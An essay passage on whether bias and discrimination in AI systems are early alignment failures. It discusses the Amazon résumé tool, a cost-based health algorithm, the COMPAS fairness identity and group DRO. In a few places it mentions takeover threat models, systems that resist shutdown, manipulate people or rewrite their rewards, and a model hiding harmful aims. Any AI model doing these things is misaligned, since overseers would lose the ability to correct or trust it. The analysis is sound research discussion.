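# Bias and discrimination in AI systems as early alignment failures

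## What it means to call a biased system misaligned

An employer uses a machine learning model to rank job applications. Two applicants are equally qualified, but the model ranks the one with a name common among white Americans above the one with a name common among Black Americans.

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what is at fault when a hiring model discriminates. Some call the model misaligned because they see the same fault in it as in any AI system that works toward something other than what people wanted, including the far more capable future systems that some of them fear could escape human control. Others say that the model copied the prejudice in the hiring records it learned from, or that the employer was wrong to let a model rank people at all. The first view calls for changing how developers train models, the second for changing the data, and the third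 for changing the employer's procedures.

### Bias, discrimination and alignment

As Wood and Edenberg note in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023), computer scientists, legal scholars and ethicists use "bias" for anything from a neutral deviation from a standard to outright injustice, and the confusion hinders action on clear cases. Here, "bias" means a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes social groups, whether or not the difference is wrongful. For example, a medical model should assign women a higher risk of breast cancer than men, and doing so makes it biased in this sense. "Discrimination" is a narrower term for wrongful or unlawful disadvantage to people because of their group membership, or through a rule that burdens one group without justification.

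US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, while disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that burdens one group more than others. If the screening model lowers a score because a name suggests that the applicant is Black, that is disparate treatment. If it lowers the score of everyone with a two-year gap in employment, that is disparate impact, because women leave work to raise children more often than men do.

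An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the relevant people want. In this section, the relevant people are those who design the system, use it or are affected by its decisions, except where a source defines the group more narrowly. The choice of whom to include matters for the screening model because the employer and the rejected applicant may want different things from it.

### How a model is trained, and two ways it can fail

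Nobody writes down the rule by which a machine learning model ranks applicants. Developers choose a set of examples and an objective function, and an algorithm searches for a rule that does well on both. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the objective function as a mathematical expression that takes a large value when the model performs badly and a small one when it performs well. Training then consists of adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its output, little by little so that the value falls. For a screening model with n past applications, the quantity to reduce might be

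L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is an application, yᵢ is the label attached to it (say, whether the company hired the person), f_θ(xᵢ) is the score that the model gives under parameters θ, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. Language models, which produce text, go through a longer process. They first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Then comes post-training, a further round of training meant to make the model helpful and harmless. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Bias can enter at any of these stages. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), for instance, deals with demographic bias that spreads into language models from skewed or prejudiced human preferences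 in post-training.

A specification failure occurs when the objective or label used in training differs from what people wanted. Rudner and Toner separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer puts into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Their hiring example is a résumé tool Amazon developed to rate applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the tool learned to give high ratings to people who resembled them. After several months the engineers found that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Resemblance to past hires was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and the gap between this proxy and candidates' actual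 strength depended on gender.

In a generalization failure, by contrast, the training examples are acceptable. Suppose the labels accurately record how well each person did the job, but most of the strong performers in the sample happened to play in the same men's football league. A model that awards points for the league will fit those examples well but underrate women in other applications. In the formula, a specification failure lies in the labels yᵢ or the penalty ℓ, so a low L(θ) is itself misleading. In a generalization failure, L(θ) measures the right thing, but only on the n applications in the sample, and the errors appear on other applications.

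### Two fields with different origins

Alignment research grew out of concern about machines that did not yet exist. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who rely on a machine they cannot effectively interfere with must be certain they have given it the purpose they "really desire". According to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on the catastrophic risks of highly advanced systems, and researchers with other interests picked it up later.

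Fairness researchers began by studying systems already in use. Early landmarks include a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs did worse on darker-skinned and female faces. Fairness researchers asked which people a system's errors harmed, while alignment researchers mostly asked whether a system would do what its operator intended, and usually imagined only one operator.

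### The claim in its original forms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, gives the fullest early argument that the two fields share a subject. It compares an AI system's reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, with an employment contract. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, so that the agent's interests matched the principal's exactly. Such contracts are almost never possible because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some conduct.

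Each obstacle has a counterpart in machine learning. Designers fail to think of some situations, decide that covering others is too much work, and care about some things that they cannot teach a machine with known techniques. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and that researchers should stop treating them as ordinary engineering mistakes.

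Human contracts leave things out, but law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later placed in its path, the robot ignores it, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because she knows that courts, employers and custom would hold the damage against her. Her contract therefore has an implied term about vases. The example suggests why it is safer to ask a recruiter than a model to find people like the company's best staff. The recruiter knows that the law forbids some ways of following that instruction. Recruiters don't always obey the law, though. Legislatures banned discrimination in hiring because employers kept discriminating, and a model that learns from employers' decisions learns from that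 discrimination too.

On this account, an AI is misaligned whenever it chooses its behavior using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this definition to problems of fairness and bias, which they call "fundamentally alignment problems" because the technical work on them tries to match decisions to a complicated human goal, such as telling job applicants apart by ability but not by gender or race. They also apply it to the problem of building a machine that does not resist being switched off.

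They also borrow a warning from the economics of incentives. If a school pays teachers by test scores, teachers will drill pupils for the test and neglect what it leaves out, so it may be better to tie less of their pay to scores. A company that rewards a screening model only for agreeing with past decisions runs a similar risk with fairness, which it has not measured. These arguments by analogy show that we should expect wrong objectives, but not how much of the discrimination in real systems comes from them.

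*The Alignment Problem*, by the journalist Brian Christian, brought the idea to a wide readership in 2020. The book groups résumé filters with gender biases and risk scores for bail and parole with potentially existential risks. In a later interview, *Brian Christian* (Wood, 2024), he describes the problem as how to be sure that machine learning systems, which learn from examples, learn the right things from the right examples and then behave as expected. This description covers both specification and generalization failures.

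Christian described how he arrived at the view in a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021). He began work on the book in 2016. ProPublica's report on COMPAS came out that summer, as did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that restated abstract worries about AI as practical problems in machine learning. Christian had a hunch that the safety and fairness agendas were "part of the same project", whether the system was a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with a hundred billion. About half the people he spoke to agreed. Dario Amodei, lead author on "Concrete Problems" and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level. Christian's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that more people have since come around to the view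 than have left it.

Gabriel and Ghazavi specify more carefully what a biased system fails to align with. They list cases of bias in language processing, criminal justice, face analysis and health care, and say that these technologies match neither key values such as fairness nor what "we as a society" want. They call this "social value misalignment". A system can be aligned with instructions, intentions, preferences or values, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Amazon's tool followed its instructions but missed the intention behind them. A tool built for an openly prejudiced employer might satisfy instructions, intentions and preferences and still be unfair. To be socially aligned, in their sense, a system has to embody principles that the people it affects would widely endorse, which is much harder than doing what one operator meant.

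The usage has since become common. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a map of the literature, has a cluster of 45 papers that treat alignment as measuring and reducing bias in language models, often without stating the moral basis for their chosen targets. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed bias under "risks from malfunctions", between reliability and loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left it out of *International AI Safety Report 2026* because they had narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other assessments. The omission is therefore not a judgment that bias belongs in another category.

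### A weak claim and a strong claim

These authors conflate two claims that need separate support. The weak claim is that discrimination by an AI system fits the definition of misalignment. The strong claim is that the causes of such discrimination will also produce catastrophic failures in more capable systems.

Whether the weak claim holds depends mostly on the definition of misalignment. It holds almost automatically under Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's definition, because rejected applicants are relevant humans and discrimination harms them. Jha and colleagues find three competing ideals in the literature. Under the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers want, so a model that excludes Black applicants for a racist employer is aligned. Under the second, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends, so the screening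 model is clearly misaligned. The third concerns future systems that might seize control, so it hardly applies to a program that sorts résumés.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. It classifies unknowing harm under "mistakes". A footnote extends "knowingly" to include an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned. Under these definitions, harm caused by the screening model could count as either misalignment or a mistake.

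The weak claim is true on several respectable definitions, so establishing it tells us little. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system is aligned or misaligned relative to some person or group, and that one model can serve its owner well while failing the people it judges. Calling the screening model misaligned means that it fails someone, but does not explain why.

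Calling a biased system misaligned also does not guarantee that work on alignment will help. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) includes the objection that alignment methods typically improve the average, while fairness concerns the distribution. Suppose a majority group makes up 90 percent of users and a minority group makes up 10 percent. If a round of training raises satisfaction from 80 to 90 in the majority but lowers it from 70 to 60 in the minority, the average rises from 79 to 87 while the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 30.

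The strong claim is a prediction, and more depends on whether it is true. Rudner and Toner give part of the argument for it. They argue that specification problems are unlikely to do major harm in narrow applications, but that developers will give more advanced systems more complex tasks in more complex settings, where a system that obeys the letter of a flawed objective can do more damage. Predicting catastrophe requires further premises. Gabriel and Ghazavi report the best-known ones, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a machine can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and nearly every goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A biased résumé ranker is not evidence for either premise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish "weakly strategic" systems, whose rewards merely diverge from human values,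 from "strongly strategic" ones, which could manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards, and they call their conclusions about the latter more speculative.

Jha and colleagues give a reason to doubt that bias and the risk of an AI takeover rise and fall together. Fears of a takeover concern systems that are too competent, while bias from poor data is often a result of incompetence and might lessen as systems improve. Fixing one problem may even worsen the other. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but it might also be better at hiding harmful aims if it had them. Others see the two concerns as more closely related. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make bland, inoffensive chatbots and so turn people against alignment. Stephen Casper shared the worry but rejected the idea that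 work on existential safety is separate from work on near-term applications.

### Two rival explanations, and what would decide between them

The alignment view in this dispute is that discriminatory behavior is a specification or generalization failure of the same kind as misalignment. This goes beyond the weak claim, and there are two rival views.

The data view is that models discriminate mainly because they reproduce patterns in unequal social data. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), for example, states that a decade of fairness research has shown that systems trained on human-generated data reproduce its prejudices and exclusions.

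According to the deployment view, discrimination arises mainly from an organization's decision to use a system, the setting in which it is used, and who is accountable for the results. LaCroix's treatment of alignment supports this view, describing it as a governance problem that institutions have to keep managing and that better design alone cannot solve.

The views are hard to tell apart in a single case because each can explain the same events. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful. The alignment view gains support if discrimination shrinks or grows when researchers keep the data fixed and change only the objective or the post-training, or if a model's decisions show a bias that was absent from the examples it learned from. The data view gains support if the size and direction of a bias follow the inequalities in the data, if models with quite different objectives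 all end up with it, and if it fades when developers correct the data. The deployment view gains support if the same model leads to discrimination at one employer but not at another, or if a model with no measurable bias still leads to discrimination because of where the employer sets the cutoff or because no one hears appeals.

Amazon's tool shows how such a test might work and why its result might be ambiguous. The engineers could have replaced the label "Amazon hired this person" with a measure of how well each person later did the job. If the penalty for women's résumés had then disappeared, the wrong target would have been the better explanation. If it had remained, managers' performance ratings might have carried the same prejudice as the hiring decisions, which would have favored the data view. Under the deployment view, what recruiters did with the star ratings also matters. Rudner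 and Toner note that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice, so the case is good evidence that the model was biased but much weaker evidence that it discriminated against anyone.

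## Systems trained toward the wrong target

The Amazon case doesn't show how much of the penalty on women's résumés came from the label. Researchers were able to test the label's effect in an algorithm used in US health care, and their result is the best evidence for the alignment view. The algorithm accurately predicted what its developers had trained it to predict for both Black and white patients, but Black patients still had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

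### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for them. The industry estimates that it applies such software to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

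Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these tools for their 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. *Against Predictive Optimization* identifies the tool as Optum's ImpactPro. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders can rarely see in commercial software, as well as the patients' later medical records. The sample covered insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

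If the score measures need, patients with the same score should be about equally sick, whatever their race. In symbols, with H for health and R for the risk score,

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where E[H | R, Black] is the average health of Black patients with score R. The data did not fit this equation. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia. Using earlier medical research, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 percent difference in mortality.

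The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the scores against costs would have found almost no racial bias. However, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poor patients with insurance may still lack transport, time off work or child care, and these obstacles affect Black patients more often. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also contribute. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

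An example shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose two patients each have a need of 10. The first sees doctors easily and costs 10, while the second struggles to get appointments and costs 7. The program enrolls everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8. If it predicts cost perfectly, it enrolls only the first patient, and more data or computing power cannot improve the predictions. A less accurate program might overestimate the second patient's cost at 9 and enroll both. This kind of bias is an exception to Jha and colleagues' suggestion that bias might lessen as systems become more competent, because a more competent system would just predict the wrong quantity more accurately.

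### The effect of changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways, one of them a simulation, how many more Black patients a better system would select. In the simulation, they compared a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure is often quoted, but the simulation used information about how sick each patient turned out to be, which a hospital does not have when it selects patients.

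The other estimate came from an experiment in which the team trained three new models using the same patients, inputs and procedure, again leaving out race. The team then tested them on the third of the data it had held back. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

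| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Predictions of total costs became somewhat less accurate, but predictions of avoidable costs were almost as accurate as before. The true effect may be larger, since people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed conditions.

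This result supports the alignment view because only the objective changed. All three models used records from the same unequal health system, but their selections differed greatly. Supporters of the data view can correctly reply that cost would have been a harmless proxy if Black and white patients had had equal access to care. Unequal access created the gap between cost and need, and the choice of label determined how far that gap affected who got help. The two views are hard to separate here because a label is both a piece of data and part of the objective. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as a change to the data, "specifically, the labels we give it".

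Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

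Whether cost was the wrong target depends partly on whose goals count. The programs exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. An insurer interested only in savings might say the algorithm did what it wanted, but total cost was a doubtful target even for that insurer. Care management programs mainly prevent the crises that put people in the hospital and do not reduce spending overall, so the insurer had reason to predict avoidable costs instead. The model that did so selected 50% more Black patients than the one that predicted total costs.

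### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that the same thing can happen wherever an algorithm learns to predict a badly measured proxy. They consider this mechanism distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, gives it a formal definition. Let Y* be the quantity that matters, such as medical need, and let Ỹ be the label that stands in for it. The label may be right on average across all patients, so that E[Ỹ] = E[Y*], and still be biased if

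E[Ỹ − Y* | Black] < 0 and E[Ỹ − Y* | white] > 0

The label understates the need of Black patients and overstates the need of white patients. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because other inputs, such as a patient's pattern of medical visits, can carry information about race.

The bias is hard to detect because developers usually have Ỹ but not Y*. They test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels, so a model that has learned a biased label perfectly shows no errors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the cost label as a misalignment between target and proxy and argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

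Adding an input can even make a model worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that developers should leave out an input if, once they have accounted for the other inputs, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. When cost is the proxy for medical need, distance from a clinic might be such an input. If people who live far away get less care and become sicker as a result, distance correlates with lower costs and greater need. A model that uses it will predict costs more accurately but rank patients by need less accurately.

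Proxies of this kind are common. Autor's examples include credit scores, which predict outcomes tied to income and so carry over inequalities in pay, and hiring algorithms that predict supervisors' ratings, which may reflect stereotypes. Text prediction is also a proxy for what language model developers want. Policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which depends on where officers patrol. If police respond to a prediction by sending more officers to a neighborhood, those officers record more crime there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction.

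The problem can also arise without machine learning. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* lists cost labels under "value misalignment" alongside formulas that doctors in the United Kingdom used to estimate kidney function. These formulas included a hand-chosen correction for ethnicity, which critics say may have distorted Black patients' results and affected who qualified for specialist care or a transplant. The comparison supports the idea that a badly chosen measure can discriminate, but it also suggests that much of what the alignment view describes is older than AI.

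A better label can also reveal a need that doctors have missed. In the lecture *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, Mullainathan (2021) described research on knee arthritis. The racial gap in reported pain was 10.6 points on a standard scale, and still 9.7 points after adjustment for the severity grade that doctors assign from X-rays. The researchers trained a model to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays alone. It found signs of damage that the usual grade does not capture and that help explain the gap, which suggests that the extra pain did not come entirely from outside the knee, for example from stress or poorer access to medication. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would have missed those signs.

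Mullainathan said that in every AI failure he knew of, the algorithm "did exactly what it was asked to do". This sums up the alignment view, although he himself blamed broken data. He explained the choice of cost by saying that people in health care often use "utilization" and "health" as if they meant the same thing.

The source of a bias also matters in law. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) argues that an organization in the European Union will struggle to justify a discriminatory result caused by a poor choice of target, because it must bear reasonable costs to avoid such mistakes. The organization has a better chance if the quality it is looking for really is unequally distributed between groups, which the paper calls "unequal ground truth". Someone who suspects discrimination usually cannot tell which cause applies, because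 antidiscrimination law generally gives them no right to see the data or the model.

Calling the label wrong in these cases assumes that there is a true target, which is a simplification even in health care. A care management program is meant to help the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient does with the program and how the same patient would have done without it, and no medical record contains both outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues follow the industry in assuming that the sickest patients benefit most, so their preferred label is also a proxy. It is a better one, and few people would object to giving extra nurses to sicker patients. People agree much less about what a fair prediction would be in criminal justice.

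### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS found that the tool's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it rated high risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the scores did not discriminate because they were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

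Each side was using a recognized definition of fairness. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2018 review by Joshua Loftus and colleagues that compares the two. Equalized odds, the standard behind ProPublica's criticism, requires that the tool rated the same share of each group high risk among people who did not reoffend, and failed to rate the same share of each group high risk among those who did. The other definition, calibration, requires that the same share of each group go on to reoffend among people the tool rated high risk.

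The two standards sound as though a good tool could meet both. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows why it usually cannot. The identity uses four quantities, each measured within a single group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those who reoffend whom the tool had not rated high risk.
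- FPR is the false positive rate, as defined above.

Take a group of N people. Of these, Np reoffend, and the tool catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so the number of correct high-risk ratings is Np(1 − FNR). For every PPV correct ratings there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong ratings is

Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The number of people who do not reoffend is N(1 − p). Dividing the wrong ratings by this number gives the false positive rate:

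FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

N cancels out. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them, and it grows with the base rate. The group that reoffends more often must then have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in two groups, whose base rates of reoffending are 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend. The tool correctly rates 350 of them as high risk and wrongly rates another 150 people as high risk. Since 500 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 150/500, or 30 percent. In the second group, 200 of every 1,000 people reoffend. The tool correctly rates 140 of them as high risk and wrongly rates 60 of the other 800 as high risk, so the false positive rate is 7.5 percent.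 A high-risk rating is correct 70 percent of the time in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one in the first group.

The developer could equalize the error rates, but only by giving up something else. If the tool wrongly rated 30 percent of non-reoffenders in the second group as high risk, as it does in the first, and still caught 140 reoffenders, it would make 240 wrong high-risk ratings. Only 37 percent of its high-risk ratings in that group would be correct, compared with 70 percent in the first. Alternatively, the developer could lower the false positive rate in the first group to 7.5 percent and keep PPV at 0.7, but the tool would then miss 82.5 percent of reoffenders in that group.

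The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because p/(1 − p) is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the tool predicts perfectly, because PPV is then 1 and neither group has any false positives. Outside such special cases, no tool can satisfy both standards, whether it uses a simple formula or the most advanced AI. The identity does not prove that COMPAS was fair, or that courts must accept a gap as large as the one ProPublica found.

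It also takes the base rates as given, and in criminal justice they depend on the label. Courts know only whom the police arrest, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrest as a standard example of a proxy for criminal behavior. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ by more than the true ones, and some of the gap in false positives comes from a bad label. Calibration to arrest records also cannot show that COMPAS treats people fairly, which weakens Northpointe's defense. The health-care algorithm was well calibrated for cost and still disadvantaged Black patients. As Loftus and colleagues note, neither calibration nor equalized odds prevents a system from preserving a bias already in the recorded outcomes.

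A perfect record of crime would remove this part of the problem, but the conflict would remain wherever true base rates differed.

### Who chooses the target

If no tool can meet every reasonable standard, someone has to decide which standard to give up. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that this decision is political. He writes that there is often no neutral way to allocate something scarce, only trade-offs between different people's needs, and that no scientific method can determine how strongly to correct for a disparity. In his view, treating fairness as a technical problem appealed to reformers partly because it seemed to avoid a partisan fight over redistribution, but that fight resumes when opponents notice that a technical correction favors one group over another.

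Hacker and colleagues make the choice visible with a method that adjusts people's scores according to a setting from 0 to 1. At 0, everyone keeps their original score. At 1, the scores of different groups have the same distribution, so the same share of each group passes any cutoff. Values in between balance rewarding individual scores against equalizing group outcomes. The mathematics does not determine the right value, and Hacker and colleagues suggest that legislatures, regulators or courts might set it in areas such as education and housing.

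Equalizing a statistic may not help the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for members of marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off. The tool that misses 82.5 percent of reoffenders could have this effect. It spares some innocent people in the first group from a high-risk rating, but if many of the later victims belong to the same group, that group also suffers much of the harm. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, regards gaps in error rates as a useful warning sign but thinks developers should never treat equal rates as a requirement.

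His more basic objection is that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, it would still be an open question whether a state should lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Someone who thinks it should not will object to any target for the tool, however accurate the label. The same problem arises, less dramatically, in medicine. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide to auditing labels, says that the ideal target for an algorithm "embodies our value system", which leaves open whose values those are.

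Defenders of the alignment view can answer that disagreement about values was part of their subject from the beginning. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat how to combine the preferences of everyone an AI system affects as an alignment problem, and they accept that it has no purely technical solution. Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they write that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own well-being. A society has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, and the result will inevitably be misaligned with some people's values.

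This reply keeps COMPAS within the field of alignment, but it weakens the alignment view as an explanation of discrimination. The health-care algorithm was a clear specification failure. Most people could agree on what it should have predicted, and changing the label removed most of the bias. People want incompatible things from COMPAS, so a developer who trains it to meet one group's standard will fail another's. Calling the tool misaligned does not tell the developer what to change.

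## Systems that learn the wrong rule from acceptable examples

Some models fail certain groups even though, unlike with COMPAS, everyone agrees on the target and the labels are correct. They rely on a misleading cue, like the men's football league in the hiring example. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they call the link between the cue and the label a spurious correlation. Because the labels are already correct, developers cannot fix the problem the way Obermeyer and colleagues did in health care, by choosing a better label.

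### Birds, backgrounds and hair color

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied shortcut learning with images. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds, and trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appeared in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could usually be right by using the background alone. In another experiment, a model classified people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as having blond or dark hair. The misleading cue was gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men.

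The usual training objective gives rare cases very little weight. Suppose that group g has n_g of the n training examples, and that the average loss within the group is L_g(θ). The loss over all the examples is then

L(θ) = Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ)

so each group counts in proportion to its size. Blond men have a weight of 0.0085 in CelebA. A model could misjudge every one of them and still be right about more than 99 percent of the photographs.

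Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and measured accuracy on new images both overall and in the group that did worst. With ordinary training, the hair-color model was right 94.8 percent of the time overall but only 41.1 percent of the time in its worst group, which is worse than random guessing. On the training photographs, it scored at least 99.9 percent in every group, so a developer who checked those results, even group by group, would have seen no problem. Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit each exception in the training data individually without learning anything that applies to new exceptions.

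The researchers then replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group. The model now had to minimize

max_g L_g(θ)

This method is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It keeps a weight for each group and raises that weight when the group's loss is high. Examples from groups with higher weights change the model more during training. The table gives accuracy on new images.

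| Training method | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group loss, standard training | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average loss, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss, strong penalty on large parameters | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

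With standard training, the new objective did not help the hair-color model, because the model's loss on the training photographs was close to zero in every group and there was no high loss left to reduce. The group objective worked well only when the researchers also kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large parameters or by stopping the training early. A model limited in this way has to make some mistakes, and the objective determines which group they fall on. With the penalty, the hair-color model classified only 40.4 percent of its worst group's training photographs correctly when trained on the average loss, and 93.4 percent when trained on the worst-group loss.

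This result passes one of the tests for the alignment view, since a change in training removed most of the gap while the photographs stayed the same. It also shows that specification and generalization failures can overlap. A developer who wants a model to work for everyone but trains it only for low average error has specified the wrong objective. Yet correcting the objective was not enough, because the model also had to generalize to new photographs.

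Supporters of the data view can point out that the cue came from the photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues kept the average loss but rebalanced training by drawing examples from each group with equal probability, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.8 to 83.3 percent, close to group DRO's 88.9 percent. Rebalancing did not help in a language task where models had learned to treat words such as "never" as a sign that two sentences contradicted each other. It lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4 to 64.8 percent, while group DRO raised it to 77.7. Both methods require someone to suspect the cue beforehand and sort the training examples by it, so an employer who has never thought about football leagues will not create a group for good workers who don't play in one.

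### Competent pursuit of an unintended goal

A hair-color model only attaches labels, but alignment researchers worry more about systems that act. Goal misgeneralization is their term for one way such systems learn the wrong rule. The system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal, even though its training rewarded only that goal.

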